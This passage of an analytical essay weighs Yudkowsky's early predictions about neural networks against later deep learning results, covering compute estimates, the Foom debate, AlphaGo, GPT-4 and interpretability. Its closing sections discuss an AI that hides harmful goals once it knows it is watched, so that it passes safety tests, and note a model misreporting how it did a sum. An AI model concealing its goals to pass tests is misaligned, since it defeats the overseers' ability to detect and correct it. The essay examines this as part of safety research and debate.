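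Going by the middle figure, Yudkowsky was right that the blind method is wasteful, but if he thought the waste would make it impractical, he was wrong, because companies could afford the computers it needed before anyone had found the theory.

He had also argued in the December post that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. One reader answered with the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke rather than heat lifted it. They had seen fabric float above a fire, and they could build things and test them. Deep learning researchers were in a similar position, with partial theories and many experiments. Some of the theories were good. For instance, networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer did not scale well, and researchers found better structures, mostly by reasoning from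 principles. So they had some understanding to work from, but nothing like the explanation of intelligence that Yudkowsky wanted first.

### Moravec's forecast

The amount of computation used in training also matters to an older dispute over whether computing power can be used to predict when AI will arrive. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning in the Foom debate and later called it the "trick that never works". His first example was Moravec, who he said had predicted human-level AI for 2010.

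A reader who went back to the book disagreed. Moravec did expect a giant machine to match the brain by 2010, but he headed the section "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and elsewhere he seems to have had the 2030s in mind. Yudkowsky thought Moravec should have expected AI as soon as one machine was fast enough. The reader found no sign that Moravec accepted this, and there is a good reason not to accept it, because training a network means running it a huge number of times. A machine that can only just run a brain-sized network can't train one in any reasonable period.

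Another reader accused Yudkowsky of lying about the book and called Moravec "a true prophet". This reader said Moravec thought progress depended on the computing power available to most researchers, usually about that of a personal computer. The first reader was less sure. Taken literally, the view attributed to Moravec implies that a trillion dollars' worth of computers, shared among 10,000 researchers in 2010, would have produced human-level AI fairly soon.

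Gwern rates Moravec's forecasts as "pretty good" but thinks he played down training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to expect things too early. Gwern also gives qualified praise to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was almost alone in expecting deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. About half of Legg's confidence came from the growth of computing power and the other half from discoveries in neuroscience that today's leading systems barely use. Even so, forecasters who counted operations came much closer than Yudkowsky thought they could, and Moravec's date of 2028, still two years away, no longer looks foolish.

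### Yudkowsky's forecasts and Hanson's

1a3orn made the most systematic attempt to score Yudkowsky. To avoid picking examples that suited one side, 1a3orn considered only disagreements in the book of the Foom debate on which strong evidence had since come in, and judged whether the later facts would have surprised Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's more.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
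|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulated brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
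| Can the right design make up for human knowledge? | Largely | No | Too unclear to call |
| Will a handful of big insights be enough? | Yes | No, it takes many small ones | Leans to Hanson |

1a3orn thinks Hanson did a little better overall, and the compute question is a major reason. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. A 1996 desktop performed something like 10⁸ operations a second, a ten-millionth of the figure used above for the brain. But according to 1a3orn, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times, and this increase was nearly always key to the improvement in performance.

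One reader saw slight support for Yudkowsky here, because people can run a decent language model on a laptop once someone else has trained it. Thinking may therefore take little computation, and only finding the right algorithm may take a lot. Another participant replied that the laptop models were much dumber than the best ones and couldn't keep learning. The laptop models are also far too big for a 1996 desktop. A small model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations for each piece of a word, so a 1996 desktop would take over two minutes to produce each piece, even if the model fitted in its memory. None of this strictly refutes the estimate, since Yudkowsky was talking about what a good enough program could do, and nobody has found that program. But he also expected algorithms to drive progress, and 1a3orn is right that he did badly on that.

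How badly the claim about the 1996 desktop failed depends on a question nobody can test. A reader asked what would have happened if someone had sent a shipment of modern chips back to 2008, or only the research papers of the following decade. The reader thought people with the papers would have got pretty far on the hardware they had, because nobody had much use for extra compute until they had algorithms that could exploit it. This is a reasonable objection to 1a3orn's remark that algorithms without huge compute "achieved approximately nothing", but it doesn't make the claim about the 1996 desktop correct.

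It is less clear who was right about insights. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn lists this among the questions that are harder to call, but sides with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader objected that the key idea of the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using more compute. Both descriptions could be true, since engineers may need a hundred small fixes to make one simple idea work on a larger scale.

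Readers also contested the verdict on sharing. 1a3orn had pointed out that people can combine two networks by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if the networks started with the same weights and shared part of their training. One reader would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. 1a3orn admits to skimming parts of the book and possibly missing some predictions. The book is mainly about how suddenly AI will take off, so the results are better evidence about Yudkowsky's general view of AI than about his criticism of neural networks.

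Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, had already criticised Yudkowsky's view of compute in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's forecasts special weight and used the Foom debate as one of several examples. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI able to improve itself. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel replied that a human-level system might well need fewer than ten million lines of code and that computing power could still be the main obstacle, a description that fits deep learning quite well. He also warned that he had deliberately chosen unflattering examples, and that Hanson "very clearly wasn't envisioning something like deep learning either".

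Gwern replied in the comments, amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. Gwern thought the decade had gone as Yudkowsky would have expected, as very simple and general designs, a few dozen lines of code long, took over one field after another. Hanson had favoured separate small models built by experts in each subject. Gwern has a strong case on generality, but also counted vastly more compute as part of Yudkowsky's picture, which is hard to reconcile with the 1996 desktop. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on having many different modules, but still thought Hanson was closer to right on the importance of compute and data.

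Neither of them brought up what may be Hanson's worst mistake, his dismissal of learning from raw data as "pure fantasy". Training a language model comes fairly close to that kind of learning. He could answer that the data isn't really raw, because people wrote it, and that the models work as well as they do because they start from what people already know.

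## What Yudkowsky conceded and what he kept

### AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. Yudkowsky responded in a Facebook post, which a user of the discussion site Hubski copied out. He wrote that people occasionally asked him what would be a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, and that AlphaGo's win was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or self-driving cars.

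AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go, and it didn't play the way chess programs do. Go has too many possible moves for the kind of search Deep Blue used in chess, so human masters rely heavily on intuition. Even without looking ahead, AlphaGo's networks played as well as programs that simulated thousands of games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations. He added that AlphaGo's success didn't make deep learning in particular "the Game Over algorithm".

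This was a big change from 2008, when he had compared an ordinary network's likeness to the brain with a voodoo doll's likeness to its victim. He still followed his old rule about analogies, because he now inferred the similarity from what the network could do rather than from what it was made of. He also suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming. Four years later GPT-3 could write a simple working app from a short prompt, so he deserves some credit for the suggestion.

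Readers of the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016) disagreed about how much the result meant. One objected that the same argument would have worked for chess, since chess and Go players use the same kind of brain, yet chess programs had not led to general intelligence. This reader added that people can learn from a single example, which neural networks then couldn't do without a lot of engineering for each task. Another answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that handles both pictures and Go may soon handle almost anything. The chess comparison is the weaker objection, because chess methods had failed at Go, whereas DeepMind had already used similar networks to learn dozens of Atari games.

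In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argued that the match fitted his side of the Foom debate because one company had jumped far ahead through a big insight and, as far as he knew, without help from the firms that already sold Go programs. He had written most of this before the fourth game, and AlphaGo's loss in that game surprised him. In an added note he admitted that machines might spend longer than he had thought in a stage where they are partly superhuman but still have flaws that a person can find and exploit. His institute had not thought about that stage in much detail.

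Hanson (2016), in *How Different AGI Software*, replied that a Go program is like a single product. One innovation by a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a product a great deal, although he thought such leaps were rare. A human-level AI would have to do nearly every mental task in the economy, which makes its range of abilities closer to that of a whole nation. Nations grow steadily because no one innovation matters very much to them. Hanson said he would take the opposite view more seriously if someone collected data on many software projects and showed that AI was an exception.

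The next version, AlphaGo Zero, gave Yudkowsky a better case when it appeared in October 2017. DeepMind trained it without any human games. The company's head, Demis Hassabis, had said they would try this in an interview that a reader posted in another LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. For each position, a single network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then explored possible continuations and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and the final results of the games, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days of playing itself, the program was superhuman.

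In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasised that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had expected such knowledge to keep any one AI from racing ahead. Yudkowsky also conceded that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

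That is a fair way to score a debate between two people, since he could be wrong and still be closer than Hanson. But the Foom debate was mostly about how fast and how widely AI would improve, while the 2008 posts were about whether anyone could build AI without understanding intelligence. On that question, AlphaGo Zero is evidence against him. DeepMind's engineers understood the game and the training procedure, but they could not explain how the trained network judged a position.

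Hanson didn't find AlphaGo Zero convincing as evidence in the Foom debate either. He replied that programmers have had simple, general and superhuman tools for decades, such as methods for sorting lists, and that one more didn't show that a few such tools would be enough for everything. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn adds that DeepMind's later StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and that language models need a large share of all human writing. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 language model lists 18 authors for its section on data, more than for its section on architecture. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but most human knowledge doesn't have these features.

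### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky explained his views on modern networks at length in September 2021, when he discussed AI risk with the researcher Richard Ngo on Discord. His institute published the transcripts that November.

He again claimed that events had favoured him over Hanson. In his account, Hanson had thought that an AI would need separate training for many specific fields. On that view, something like GPT-3 should not have existed. Yudkowsky remembered answering that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet design cars. GPT-3 then turned out to have a simpler design and to generalise more widely than he had argued. In a later comment he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had described to Hanson.

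1a3orn searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find the original prediction. In the closest passage, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to do a job like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. That prediction about breadth is to his credit, but it doesn't address whether the system would be simple or complicated. He may have made the point somewhere else, but he gave Ngo no reference. Without one, his concession that networks did more with a simpler design than he had expected is better supported than the claim that came with it.

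Yudkowsky conceded less about compute. He acknowledged that many of the interesting recent results came from using enormous amounts of it, and that if AI arrived soon, it would probably be by the same route. But he blamed this on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". 1a3orn paraphrases this as everyone being too stupid to program human-level AI on a 2008 computer, and calls it perhaps the most Yudkowskian response possible. The explanation is flawed because no amount of success with big computers could count against it.

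In a discussion later that year, Yudkowsky credited Hassabis with "predicting that deep learning would work at all", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with predicting that sheer scale would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. He listed both as bold, correct predictions and didn't claim to have made them himself. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that he had secretly seen the potential of neural networks in 2008. When Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level, he answered, "not especially that come to mind?" He explained that his theory wasn't supposed to let him predict such things except in rare cases.

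He also still doubted that making GPT-3 bigger would be enough. He described GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of "memorized shallow patterns". A program like MuZero, another of DeepMind's game players, gets stronger if its users let it search further ahead, but GPT-3 had no such setting. He expected the first dangerous AI to have one. He told Ngo that GPT-3's success was some evidence for Amodei's view, but not enough to convince him that a GPT with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would match a human.

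The number came from a forecast based on the human brain, and it shows how strong his doubt was. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so the imagined model would be about 1,700 times larger. The forecast allowed 10¹⁶ operations for each training step and 10¹³ steps, which makes

10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations,

or a thousand times the round figure of 10²⁶ used earlier for training a large model. In 2021 he was therefore unconvinced that even a very extravagant version of the blind method would reach human level without some further idea.

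### GPT-4 and the missing retraction

Yudkowsky conceded more soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to human-level AI, but that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". He added that people should notice such cases and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He was a little more cautious with another interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, saying that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" what he had expected.

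Some readers took the Fridman interview as an admission that Yudkowsky had been wrong about neural networks in general. One LessWrong writer cited it as proof that he had thought they wouldn't work. Gwern asked for the exact words, and the writer added the quotation, which is about transformers. The transformer dates from 2017, so Yudkowsky can't have been talking about it in 2008. In the interview, he admitted that he had underestimated how far one design would go as it grew. He didn't withdraw his 2008 criticism of bad analogies or of the idea that nobody needs to understand intelligence.

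Still, the admission affects how people should read the old posts. If Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks in 2016, 2021 and 2023, when he had far better examples, he very probably underestimated them in 2008 too. He has said so about the picture he gave Hanson, but he doesn't seem to have said it about "Logical or Connectionist AI?" or "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". In 2023, Bouchard searched some of Yudkowsky's published writing for an account of when, how and why he changed his mind, and had a hard time finding one.

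Bouchard also remembered a Facebook discussion from sometime between 2014 and 2017. Yudkowsky supposedly said there that deep learning's progress had changed his estimate somewhat, but that neural networks were not the "royal road" to human-level AI and that he leaned towards symbolic AI. A comment on his institute's 2025 fundraiser describes what seems to be the same discussion and dates it to 2015 or 2016. The change in his estimate is plausible, because it resembles his "Game Over" remark of January 2016. Leaning towards symbolic AI would contradict his firm statement in 2008 that GOFAI would never produce general intelligence, and Bouchard remembered that part less clearly. Another reader asked for a link, but nobody has produced the thread, and the discussion shouldn't count against him until someone does.

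The comment on the fundraiser makes a broader complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky changed his mind about deep learning at some point between 2008 and 2023 and never explained why, although he built his theory of AI risk before deep learning and now applies it to deep learning. This is a little too strong, since he did give some reasons. For example, AlphaGo changed his view of how complicated intelligence is, and GPT-4 changed his view of scale. But these reasons are scattered over Facebook posts, chat logs and interviews. He has written hundreds of thousands of words about how people should change their minds, so it's reasonable to want a few pages on how he changed his mind about deep learning.

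### Inscrutable matrices

Yudkowsky never gave up his fourth claim from 2008, that nobody can predict a good outcome from an AI that nobody understands. He made it in a short exchange near the end of a dialogue, and it has since become the argument the public knows him for.

His institute continued to raise this concern in the years between. In 2015 it illustrated the danger with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors that a human designer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed the test, but it would have failed in a room without the computer, and nobody could have learned this from a simulation that left out radio waves. The institute concluded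 that testing a very intelligent machine is essential but not sufficient.

In his 2023 TED talk Yudkowsky called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that developers nudge towards better performance until they "inexplicably start working". The man in the 2008 dialogue had said nearly the same thing, but with enthusiasm. At the time, Yudkowsky treated ignorance of how a system works as a reason both to doubt that the method would work and to fear what would happen if it did. By 2023 he was still afraid but no longer doubted that the method would work. He guessed in the talk that smarter-than-human AI was between zero and two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer.

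Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than craft it, and that reading its weights tells them about as much about its thinking as a list of someone's DNA letters tells a biologist about that person's thoughts. They also argue that a grown mind won't necessarily want what its makers rewarded. For example, evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die.

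The 2008 book chapter on global risk supports Gwern's view that safety was always Yudkowsky's main objection and that his main mistake was about timing. The two blog posts support it less well, because they are mostly about whether people had good reasons to expect success. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one argument as his main one, since he chooses his arguments based on what the other person finds hard to accept.

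A critic who had long favoured neural networks raised a different objection to Gwern's defence, writing that it doesn't help much to say other kinds of AI would have been safer if none of them ever had a chance of working. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers should have chosen a clearer method. But it doesn't make neural networks any safer, and Yudkowsky now concludes that people should stop, which doesn't require a better method to exist.

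1a3orn questioned the comparison in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that large trained networks may be easier to study than any alternative with the same abilities. A system that knows as much as a language model has to store that knowledge somewhere, and millions of hand-written rules would be hard to understand too. A network at least repeats the same few operations many times, and researchers can record every number in it, change one and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

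Networks are also simpler inside than they might have been. Researchers can often find a concept by recording the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, on texts that involve the concept and on texts that don't. Subtracting the average h for the second group from the average for the first gives a direction v. Adding a positive multiple of v to h often makes the network's output involve the concept more. Gwern acknowledges this surprising regularity but says that the networks remain inscrutable, and quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda saying that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do".

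Researchers have since explained some of what neural networks do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. In his 2007 parable, Yudkowsky had imagined networks that did sums without anyone ever knowing how, and people now know quite a lot about how this model does this sum. But the researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

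### Predicting without understanding

Even if neural networks remain mostly opaque, people may still be able to predict what they will do, as Yudkowsky's own essay on AlphaGo illustrates. Professional players could not explain AlphaGo's moves, and he told them not to trust their impression that some were mistakes. But he was still willing to predict that the moves would lead to a win, because he knew DeepMind had trained the program to win. Such a prediction can fail, as it did when the program lost the fourth game, but it was still reasonable.

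With a language model, it's harder to know what the training has produced. Patel suggested to Yudkowsky in 2023 that a model trained on human writing would start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character doesn't become that character, and that a model has to be able to play everyone on the Internet. He thought human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but that the chance started so low that it would still be almost zero. His reply shows that imitating people doesn't prove a model is like them, but not that the chance started near zero. Not knowing what is inside a model doesn't show that either, because it gives no more reason to be sure the model is bad than to be sure it's good.

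To get from "we don't know" to "it will go badly", Yudkowsky also has to explain why good behaviour in tests won't last. He sketched an explanation in 2021. An AI with harmful goals might at first pursue them openly, then work out that its operators are watching and hide them. The operators would see the bad behaviour stop and believe they had fixed it.

Testing can make up for a lack of understanding while an AI is unable to hide its goals, but much less so once it can hide them. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes a safety test 99 percent of the time. If an untrustworthy one passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the AI is trustworthy by about five (0.99 ÷ 0.20). If the untrustworthy one recognises the test and passes 97 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.02, which is almost no evidence.

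Developers might not need a full explanation of the network to deal with this, because a tool that reliably showed when a model was concealing something would make the tests informative again. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved partly in this direction. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
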